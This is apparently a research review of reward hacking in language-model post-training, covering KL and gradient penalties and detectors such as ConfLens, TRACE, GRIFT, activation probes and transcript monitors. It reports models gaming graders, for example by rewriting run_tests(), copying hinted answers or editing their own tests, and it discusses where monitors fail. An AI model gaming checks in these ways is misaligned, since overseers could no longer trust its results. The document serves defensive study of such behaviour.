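Developers have long used KL penalties on completions to limit reward hacking, with mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended requests. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored each answer from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The judge had learned from the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the trained Llama models. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar hacking at every weight, based on the larger model's grades.

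A standard result about the best possible policy under a KL penalty suggests why. Let β be the weight of the penalty, r the reward, h a hack and g a genuine solution. At the optimum,

$$\frac{p^*(h\mid x)}{p^*(g\mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(g\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(h)-r(g)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the hack and the solution earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and hacks stay as rare relative to solutions as they were in the reference model. If a judge gives the hack 3 points more and β is 0.1, the exponential is about 10 trillion, so even an extremely rare hack can become more common than the solution. The real factor will differ because GRPO rescales rewards and training stops short of the optimum. But a penalty on completions should still work much better against a hack that earns the same reward as a correct answer than against one that a judge scores above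 any honest answer.

Kwa proves a more extreme version of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning huge overestimates are not rare enough, a model can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without becoming any more useful than the base model. Raising one output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of reverse KL. If the reward overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10. The reward models Kwa tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, and the penalty can work in that case.

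One response is to keep the penalty on the model's behaviour but change how it measures distance. *Correlated Proxies* proves that staying close to a reference policy can prevent reward hacking, and a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, recommends chi-squared divergence over KL. Chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1$$

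Chi-squared divergence is about 100 for the one-in-a-million output above, but only 0.67 when training raises the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 80%. Reverse KL for the correct answer is 0.33 nats, four times as high as for the hack. Chi-squared therefore penalises sudden growth in rare outputs far more heavily than ordinary improvement, while reverse KL penalises the improvement more in this example.

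### When a KL penalty costs accuracy

A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also preserves any hacks that training would have removed. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) demonstrates this in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and learns to multiply single digits, with 64 prompts and 100 possible answers. For each prompt, a faulty checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong one. Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts for which the checker accepted the same wrong answer.

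When each wrong answer earned reward on only one prompt, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. The other 63 prompts penalised that answer, and the penalty carried over to the rewarded prompt through the shared weights. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model, hacking no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer, which confirms that shared weights were responsible.

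When the same wrong answer earned reward on every prompt, and so was never penalised, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points at a higher learning rate. A KL penalty is more useful in this case, because the starting model hacks less than the model that training would produce. It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models, because Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the model beforehand and each answer was only two digits long.

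### Holding completions fixed under another system prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested a different penalty against an exploit that works on every problem. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution. Because of a flaw, the grader accepts a version of that function written by the model, so an empty test earns the same maximum reward as a correct program.

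Their penalty, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), might sound like a constraint on the prompt, but it applies to completions. During training, the model receives a system prompt describing an expert programmer, written s below. The penalty uses the same problems with no system prompt, written s₀:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\big)\Big]$$

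The current model generates completions y without the system prompt, and the penalty keeps its predictions on those completions close to the original model's. No term applies to the tokens of the problem or the system prompt, so the result can't support the claim that fixing predictions on prompt tokens prevents hacking.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models under four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking. The table gives the range across the four prompts, averaged over three runs per method.

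| Training | True accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3–43.3% | 0% |
| GRPO | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 38.9–42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO with PPR | 42.7–45.1% | 0–0.2% |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented hacking as well as PPR did. This fits the formula for the optimum, because the exploit earned no more than a correct solution and the original model never used the exploit in these tests. Accuracy averaged about 4 points higher with PPR, or six of the 150 test problems, but it varied by several points between runs, so confirming the advantage would require a larger test.

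Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR may work by making the model less likely to discover the exploit. In supervised fine-tuning on hacked solutions, a forward-KL version of the penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's hacking rate under other system prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt the rate rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. The model could therefore still learn to hack from examples despite the penalty. Reinforcement learning provides no examples, so the model has to find the exploit by chance before it can earn reward for it.

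The prompt KL penalty might also work this way. If so, it could fail on a model that already hacks occasionally, which is realistic after earlier rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prevent hacking without holding any predictions fixed. If J is the average reward, they maximise

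$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The second term steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights would greatly change the reward. They argue that a faulty reward is often wrong at such peaks. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only if it contains one odd arrangement of brackets. Their proof assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which holds exactly for text.

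Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, with the reward coming from either an exact check of the answer or the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The table shows true accuracy on the test set.

| Training | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
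| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge, the unregularised 1.5B model lost almost all its ability to answer correctly. The KL penalty prevented most of that loss, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, possibly because this judge had access to the true answer, so a correct solution could earn the highest score and a hack had less of an advantage. Gradient regularisation worked even better, although the 1.5B figures seem to come from single runs. In one set of experiments, it increased the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the completions took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%.

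Gradient regularisation may also reduce prompt drift. By the first-order formula for a small training step, the change in a prompt's log-probability can't exceed the product of the step size and the lengths of two gradients:

$$|\Delta\log p(x)| \lesssim \eta\,\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert$$

A smaller reward gradient lowers this limit for each step, but drift can still accumulate over a run. Measuring prompt KL in these models would show whether a method that prevents hacking for other reasons also keeps prompt predictions steady. If prompt predictions drifted as much as usual and the models still didn't hack, then prompt drift alone would not be enough to cause hacking.

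Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began, but they warn against relying on it to detect hacking. A faulty reward could also have a broad, flat peak at the wrong behaviour, where the gradient would be small.

### Preventing hacking and detecting it

The ICML abstract supports the claim that constraining predictions on the prompt can prevent reward hacking, at least on its three tasks. It reports no measurements of prompt drift, so it doesn't show whether a developer could detect hacking by measuring drift in an ordinary training run.

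Prompt drift may not be a useful warning of hacking, even if preventing the drift prevents hacking. Freezing all of a model's weights would also prevent it from learning to hack, but a change in the weights doesn't reveal hacking, because honest learning changes them too. The accuracy results suggest that models can learn these tasks with their prompt predictions held nearly fixed. They don't show that prompt predictions stay fixed when a model learns honestly without the penalty, and Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary SFT with masked prompts makes prompts less probable.

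The penalty would also make prompt drift less useful for monitoring, because it keeps drift small in every run, even if the model finds a way to hack without changing its predictions on the prompt. A developer who relied on drift to find the remaining hacks, which could be up to 3% of responses, might see nothing unusual.

An experiment could connect the two claims using Zhao and colleagues' programming task. A researcher could train one group of models with the flawed grader and another with a repaired grader that ignores any test function the model writes. Both groups would have the same prompts, starting model and number of steps, and no KL penalty. At every checkpoint, the researcher would record the hacking rate and measure prompt KL and prompt perplexity on training prompts, held-out prompts and unrelated text. If prompt predictions drifted more under the flawed grader before hacking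 became common, drift could serve as an early warning. If they drifted equally in both groups, drift would be useless for detecting hacking, even if penalising it prevented hacking.

The comparison should focus on the period before hacking takes over. Once every sampled completion hacks successfully, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO stops updating the model. Meanwhile, the group with the repaired grader continues to learn and may also drift.

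To test causation, the researcher could then repeat the flawed-grader runs with several values of λ and check whether hacking falls as the penalty allows less drift. Other runs would apply the same kind of penalty to random tokens, at a strength that limits weight change equally. If only the prompt penalty prevented hacking, a general restraint on learning couldn't explain the result. Some runs could also start from a model that already hacks on a few percent of problems, to test whether the penalty still works once the model has found the exploit.

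## How likelihood signals compare with other detectors of reward hacking

Developers already have several detectors for reward hacking during training. To improve on them, shifts in prompt and completion likelihood would have to reveal hacks earlier, more reliably or with less compute. Some detectors need only the model's output probabilities, while others need its gradients, its internal activations or a second model that reads its output.

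Many studies score a detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). F1 depends on how common hacks are. If a share r of responses are hacks, a detector that flags every response has an F1 of 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.67 when r is 50% and 0.95 when r is 90%.

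### Estimating the probability of a known exploit

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure a model's tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It used importance sampling. A helper model writes the opening words of a chain of reasoning that tends to end in an exploit, and the model under test continues from there. The estimate then corrects for how unlikely the tested model was to write that opening itself. With m openings z drawn from the helper's distribution q,

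$$\hat p(\text{hack}\mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{hack}_i]\;\frac{p_\theta(z_i\mid x)}{q(z_i\mid x)}$$

Suppose the helper writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, the tested model would write it once in a million attempts, and half of the continuations are exploits. On average, that opening adds 0.5 in a million to the estimate, which is its true contribution.

EleutherAI tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It fine-tuned the model on 14 kinds of exploit in programming problems and measured how often the model used ten other kinds. The helper was a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those ten kinds without any reasoning.

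| Checkpoint | Estimated hacking rate | Measured hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first three estimates in the table were too low by factors ranging from 60 to almost 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose by half, and the last estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. EleutherAI traced the underestimates to early hacks in which the model reasoned normally and happened to write exploitative code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", so openings that plan an exploit missed the most common way exploits arose.

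The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used it to predict whether the hacking rate would ever exceed 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.27 and 0.52. A simpler indicator, the log-probability of sample exploits placed directly after the prompt, gave 0.50 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

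That last result is the closest existing test of whether a shift in completion likelihood gives early warning of hacking. The shift may have failed as a warning because fine-tuning on any code makes code more likely to come straight after a prompt, whether or not the code cheats. The test was also small, with six exploits that emerged and ten that did not. Eight of those ten probably came from control training on other data, so even the perfect score mostly reflects the difference between a model trained on exploits and models that weren't.

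EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning because it allowed many more experiments, its learning curve was more predictable, and the reinforcement learning software had compatibility problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in earlier reinforcement learning attempts, Qwen3 models learned to hack very slowly in this environment unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. It is therefore unknown whether the slopes would predict hacking in a reinforcement learning run. The method also needs examples of each exploit to train the helper, so it can't be used to monitor for hacks nobody has thought of.

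### Confidence that rises too early

A model that takes a shortcut may settle on its answer before it has done the reasoning. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) base a detector, ConfLens, on this. After each step of a response's reasoning, they make the model answer immediately and measure its confidence. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the reasoning completed, and a larger area suggests a shortcut.

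Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of shortcut. In one, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In another, each mathematics question in the training data had its answer as its ID number, and the model learned to copy it. In the third, the checker accepted any mathematics answer divisible by 5. They labelled a response as a shortcut if its success disappeared when they removed the hint or repaired the checker. These labels miss some shortcuts, because a model may copy the hint on a question it could have solved without it.

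When confidence was measured as the likelihood of the correct answer, AUROC on mathematics was 0.947 for the disguised hints but 0.100 for the faulty checker. The second score means that the honest response was rated more shortcut-like than the actual shortcut in 90% of pairs. Training with the faulty checker had led the model to give wrong answers, so committing early to one of them lowered the likelihood of the right answer. Reversing the score would fix this, but a developer would need to know in advance what kind of hack to expect.

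The answer perplexity that Yan and colleagues tracked is the same measure taken before any reasoning, so it has the same limitation. It may fall when a model recalls or copies the right answer, but there is no reason to expect it to fall when the model learns to earn reward with a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues avoid needing a correct answer by measuring the entropy of the first answer token instead. This version scored 0.874 on the disguised hints and about 0.9 on the faulty checker.

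TRACE, a method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), looks for the same early commitment by sampling. It cuts the reasoning short at several points, has the model answer from each one, and records how often the answer earns the reward. A model that is hacking can often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning. TRACE requires the reward checker and many extra samples, but no probabilities. The table compares F1 scores for the two methods, and for GPT-4o reading the response, at detecting hacking by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

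| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o monitor | TRACE | ConfLens with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, disguised hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

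TRACE and ConfLens were equally good at finding the mathematics shortcuts learned in training, but ConfLens did better on code. ConfLens was also 11 to 18 times faster across the three models tested, taking 0.2–0.4 seconds per response. Both methods were less accurate early in training, when the model used the shortcut only some of the time and a warning would be most useful. The scores also depend on thresholds chosen using labelled validation data.

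Aggregate likelihood measures look less promising. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports that the KL loss rose in parallel for hacking and non-hacking models, so it didn't distinguish them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also considers KL insufficient for detection, because a rare exploit adds little to it.

Likelihood has a similar weakness in detecting contamination from reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that supervised training leaves unusually low perplexity on the texts a model has seen, but training for reward doesn't necessarily do so. Its method instead compares the model's reasoning before and after the model is asked to critique itself. The reasoning changes more on questions that were not in the training data.

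### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, classify responses by how training on them would change the model. Their method, GRIFT, adds small trainable matrices to five layers and computes the gradient of the response's log-likelihood with respect to them. A random projection compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers, the "fingerprint". GRIFT then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and GPT-5.3 reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. If d_hack and d_honest are a fingerprint's squared distances from the two centres, the response's hacking score is

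$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}+e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}}$$

GRIFT's F1 was around 0.8 on logic puzzles and programming problems, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. A transcript monitor scored about 0.4 on the puzzles and 0.1 on the programming problems. Wang and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 25% over both methods. They also compared gradients with other representations of the same responses on mathematics problems with disguised hints.

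| Training step | GRIFT | Clustered activations | Clustered text embeddings | Linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The first two columns suggest that gradients contain information that activations clustered the same way do not. The last column is harder to believe, since a classifier trained on labels should normally beat unsupervised clustering.

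The collapse at step 20 makes it unclear what F1 measures here. By then, 92% of responses were hacks, so if F1 measured the detection of hacks, flagging every response would have scored 0.96. F1 may instead measure how well a method finds honest responses, in which case the early scores need a baseline too. In the step 5 sample that Wang and colleagues describe, 261 of 370 responses were honest, so calling them all honest would score 0.83, above GRIFT's 0.77.

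Stronger evidence comes from using the detectors to choose training data. Wang and colleagues stopped a run before hacking took over, sampled responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on those that each detector classified as honest. In mathematics, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed a test that swapped the hint for a wrong one, compared with 71% for TRACE. The model then honestly solved 37.1% of mathematics problems with GRIFT, 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% with random selection. The corresponding figures for programming problems were 23.3%, 15.4% and 15.9%.

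GRIFT's running time is unclear. Wang and colleagues report 2.82 minutes per sample. At that rate, checking the 256 completions from a typical training step would take about 12 hours. Computing the gradient for one response should be far quicker, so a "sample" may include more than one response.

The fingerprints could also help explain prompt drift. Before the random projection, a researcher could calculate the inner product of each response's gradient with the prompt's gradient to check whether training on hacked responses lowers prompt likelihood more than training on honest ones does.

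### Activation monitors

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before the model it would monitor had begun to hack. They used another language model to write solutions to programming problems. In some solutions it exploited the grader, in others it considered an exploit but rejected it, and in the rest it never considered one. They then fed this text to GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network on the resulting activations to recognise passages that adopt or carry out an exploit.

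The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.995 on individual tokens when applied, unchanged, to a version of the model that had hacked frequently after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hack and 14 other responses. Ten of those 14 contained passages that a language-model judge had marked as hacking-related, including one in which the model committed to an exploit but the response ended before it submitted any code. The monitor also outperformed a linear probe trained on the same activations.

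The token score excludes passages that merely consider hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify. The developers also knew the exploits in advance. The response labels came from fixed rules applied to the final code, so a developer facing only these exploits could run the rules instead. This kind of monitor is more valuable for hacks that no rule covers.

In a small experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer, which the prompt showed as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model was copying that number every time. A linear probe on its activations then separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the output with the number in the prompt separated them perfectly and needed no access to the model. Even the model's output probability scored 0.91. A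 probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, scored only 0.565.

When the checker also required several lines of working, which would have made copying harder to spot, the model learned to solve the problems instead of copying. The experiment therefore produced no disguised hacks that a probe could have helped detect. The results, which come from single runs of one very small model, suggest that probes add little where a program can recompute the right answer.

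Activation monitors don't always require examples of hacks from the task. *From Rebound to Remedy* derives a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of everyday sentences, such as one about closing a support ticket without fixing the problem and one about resolving it. In two models that learned to rewrite their own tests, the average score along this direction rose with the hacking rate. It stayed level in runs where the models couldn't edit the tests. The score separated hacked from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51–0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. If the 0.97 pools responses from the whole run, it could partly reflect timing, since most successful hacks came late.

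In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive at any moment. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies' activations. They tested it on copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets, using GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the label. The classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

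This classifier learned to identify which copy produced an activation, not whether a response was a hack. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces even when a model processes unrelated text, so the classifier may partly detect the training data. During reasoning, its signal was strongest early on in Llama and towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that reads only one part of a response may work for one model family and fail for another.

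### A second model reading the transcript

Transcript monitors use another language model to judge whether a response cheats. They need no access to the weights and can produce explanations of their findings. They did poorly in the comparisons above, but those comparisons understate their ability.

The prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o includes the response but not the question, so the monitor can't detect that an answer matches a number in the question. Wang and colleagues included the question, but their monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, while GRIFT used the much stronger GPT-5.3 to label its clusters. They describe their monitor as representative of text-based methods, not as an upper bound. Using GPT-5.3 as the monitor too would make the comparison fairer.

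*From Rebound to Remedy* gives a more favourable result. During training, Claude 4.5 Haiku judged each response with a general instruction to look for attempts to exploit the evaluator, and responses it flagged as hacks lost reward. Phi-4-mini ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% without a penalty, 31.6% with this judge's penalty, and 24.9% with the better of two penalties based on the shortcut direction. The corresponding rates for Llama-3.2-3B were 78.9%, 23.6% and 15.1%.

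### Forecasting hacking before training

SimHack doesn't detect hacks in a model at all. Instead, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast the training step at which half of a model's responses will be hacks, before the run begins. They start by sampling the untrained model to estimate the probability that it will answer each prompt correctly, hack it, or do neither. A simulator then updates those probabilities at every step:

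$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \eta\,\big(b + A\odot u\big)$$

Here u is how far training has moved each prompt's log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, η is the learning rate relative to that of the reference runs, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A and b depend on which simulated responses earned reward, and they also allow a hack on one prompt to make hacks on other prompts more likely. Deng and colleagues fit these effects to completed runs of a smaller model.

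The forecasts covered eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference. They were off by 11.3% on average for the median onset of reward hacking, compared with 23.5% for forecasts based on five real runs of each set-up. The forecast and observed onset times had a rank correlation of 0.85. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, perhaps because hacking never reached 50% within the run. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

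The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, against 49 for a single run of the larger model, so SimHack saves compute when a developer compares several set-ups. Deng and colleagues used it to choose the order of training problems, and real runs with those orders lasted 96.6% longer on average before hacking took over. But the simulator needs a separate detector to label every response in the reference runs, so it can only forecast hacks that this detector recognises.

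### Why every detector needs outside information

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why no training record is enough by itself to identify reward hacking. Suppose a checker accepts both "12" and "15" as answers to the same question. Either "12" is correct and "15" is a hack, or the reverse. If the checker, starting model and training algorithm are the same, both cases produce identical prompts, samples, probabilities and gradients. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same verdict in both cases, which makes it wrong in one of them.

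The detectors above avoid this limit by using outside information. EleutherAI supplied known exploits, GRIFT has a judge read 32 responses, and TRACE relies on the assumption that hacking takes less reasoning than honest work. A detector based on prompt and completion shifts would also need such an assumption. The assumption that hacking disturbs prompt predictions more than honest learning does has not yet been properly tested.

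### A head-to-head test

No published study appears to have tested how well falling prompt likelihood combined with rising completion likelihood detects reward hacking on labelled runs. Yan and colleagues plot the divergence but give no detection threshold or error rates. EleutherAI's log-probability baseline covers only completions. The prompt KL penalty prevents hacking, but that doesn't show that hacking can be detected by measuring the drift it penalizes.

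A fair comparison needs an exact score fixed in advance. For a checkpoint t, one candidate is

$$S_t = \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_t(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_0(x)} + \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_t(y\mid x)}$$

where x and y are fixed prompts and reference solutions and 0 marks the start of training. S rises when prompts become less predictable and solutions more so. Researchers should report the two terms separately as well, because the faulty-checker result suggests that the second may point the wrong way. A version with sample exploits as y would show whether knowing the hack in advance helps.

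Prompt likelihood is the same for every completion of a given prompt at a given checkpoint, so it can't show which of those completions is a hack. It can only help distinguish prompts, checkpoints or whole runs. The test should therefore cover both identifying hacked responses, where prompt likelihood is at a disadvantage, and predicting which runs will start hacking, where it might be useful.

Deng and colleagues have built a suitable environment. It has the same flaw as the environment Zhao and colleagues used, in that the model can write its own test function. Hidden tests provide labels independent of the reward. Deng and colleagues plan to release the responses, rewards and labels from 325 runs. Computing likelihoods, gradients and activations also requires model weights, which the described records don't include, so researchers would probably have to repeat some runs and save checkpoints.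 Deng and colleagues' runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13 GPU-hours each. Twenty runs with the flawed grader and twenty with a repaired one would take roughly 530 GPU-hours.

Forty runs would be enough to tell a good detector from a useless one, but not to rank two good ones, since the standard error would be about 0.07 for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8. A detector might also succeed by recognising some other effect of the repaired grader. A harder test would use runs that all have the same flawed grader, only some of which end in hacking. In the number puzzles of *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight ordinary models learned to hack, but after fine-tuning on data that included hacks, all the models tested did so within 100 steps. Researchers could vary the amount of that data until only some runs hack. They could then label the runs using the true reward, which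 the environment withholds from training.

Every detector should receive the same labelled examples and score the same checkpoints, and researchers should report three results for each:

- **AUROC**, separately for responses and for runs.
- **Lead time**, the number of steps between the first alarm and the point where 5% of responses are hacks, with the alarm threshold set on separate runs so that one clean run in twenty raises an alarm.
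- **Compute cost** per checkpoint, including any extra samples and calls to another model.

Slow detectors would look good if lead time were measured to the 50% mark that Deng and colleagues use. If 5% of responses are hacks, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, so a competent person reading the sample would already have noticed the hacking.

Based on Zhang and colleagues' timings, ConfLens would take between one and two minutes to check 256 completions, TRACE 16 to 18 minutes, and the GPT-4o monitor under a minute. Prompt and completion shifts need no new samples, so they may well take the least time to compute. But transcript monitoring is already fast, so even a perfect likelihood signal would save little time unless it detected reward hacking earlier.

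The test should also cover exploits absent from the labelled examples. Testing only on known exploits favours rules and trained monitors, whereas drift in prompt likelihood might not depend on how the model cheats. Even if prompt drift is a weak detector by itself, it could be useful alongside a transcript monitor if it catches runs that the monitor misses.

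## Using likelihood shifts for oversight

Recording likelihood shifts takes so little compute that a developer can do it in every run, and the shifts can help the developer decide which runs to inspect more closely. Nobody has yet established how large a shift should cause concern.

### Running the check

Before training, the developer selects three fixed sets of text: a sample of the training prompts, similar prompts held out of training, and unrelated passages to measure general forgetting. The developer also pairs each prompt in the first two sets with a fixed completion, such as a reference solution. If the developer knows of a likely exploit, they can add an example of it as a second completion.

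At every checkpoint, the developer runs the model over each prompt followed by its completion and records the log-probability of every token. Because language models process text from left to right, a single forward pass gives the likelihoods of both the prompt and the completion. Subtracting the starting model's values leaves five curves, three for the prompts and passages and two for the completions. Prompt and completion curves should stay separate, since averaging them would reintroduce the length problem of full-text perplexity.

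Saving the value for every token as well as the averages is worthwhile because it lets someone recompute the averages without the chat template or find the few tokens responsible for a rise. The values for 420,000 tokens take up less than 2 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

That token count is based on 300 texts per set, with 200-token prompts and passages and 400-token completions. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per checkpoint. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 15 seconds.

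An RLVR run of 200 steps, each with 256 completions of 1,000 tokens, needs roughly 410 million operations per parameter, since generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. Scoring 20 checkpoints needs 17 million, or about 4% as many. Its share of GPU time should be smaller, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than scoring it.

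Measuring how much drift is normal requires clean training runs, each of which costs as much as the run under examination. Repeating a company's largest training run this way is impractical, so the developer would have to rely on smaller models or earlier runs and accept a less certain threshold for abnormal drift.

Several clean runs make a better baseline than one, because runs that differ only in their random seed can drift by different amounts. If the change in mean surprise varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard error with 300 prompts is about 0.017. A rise of 0.05 nats would then be clearly distinguishable from noise in the choice of prompts, but it could still be ordinary variation between runs. Small test sets can also give unreliable results. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose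 ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

### Confounds in the text

The chat template can reverse the apparent direction of a prompt shift. The template may be absent from a base model's training data, and fine-tuning quickly makes its tokens easier to predict. In a prompt with 40 template tokens and a 60-token question, if surprise falls by 2.9 nats on each template token and rises by 0.2 nats on each question token, the average over all 100 tokens falls by 1.04 nats. A developer would conclude that the prompt had become easier to predict, although the question had become harder. Keeping the template in the context but leaving its tokens out of the average avoids this error.

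Tokenisation causes a related problem at the point where the prompt ends, because a tokeniser may merge the last character of the prompt with the first of the completion. Saving the token numbers once and reusing them at every checkpoint prevents this. If two models have different tokenisers, the developer can divide by the length of the text in bytes, B, instead of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

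The software that computes the probabilities should also stay the same. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate text and another to train, and Verma describes runs in which the two computed different probabilities for the same tokens. If a developer switches to a faster program halfway through a run, the curves may jump even though the weights have hardly changed.

Completion length affects comparisons between different completions, but not the curves for fixed completions. The first tokens of a solution are often harder to predict because they have less context, so a short solution can have higher perplexity just because it is short. Comparing only the first 100 tokens of each solution removes much of the difference.

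Completions that the model samples during training need more care, because both the text and the weights change. Write y₀ for samples from the starting model and y_t for samples from checkpoint t. The change in log-perplexity then splits into two parts:

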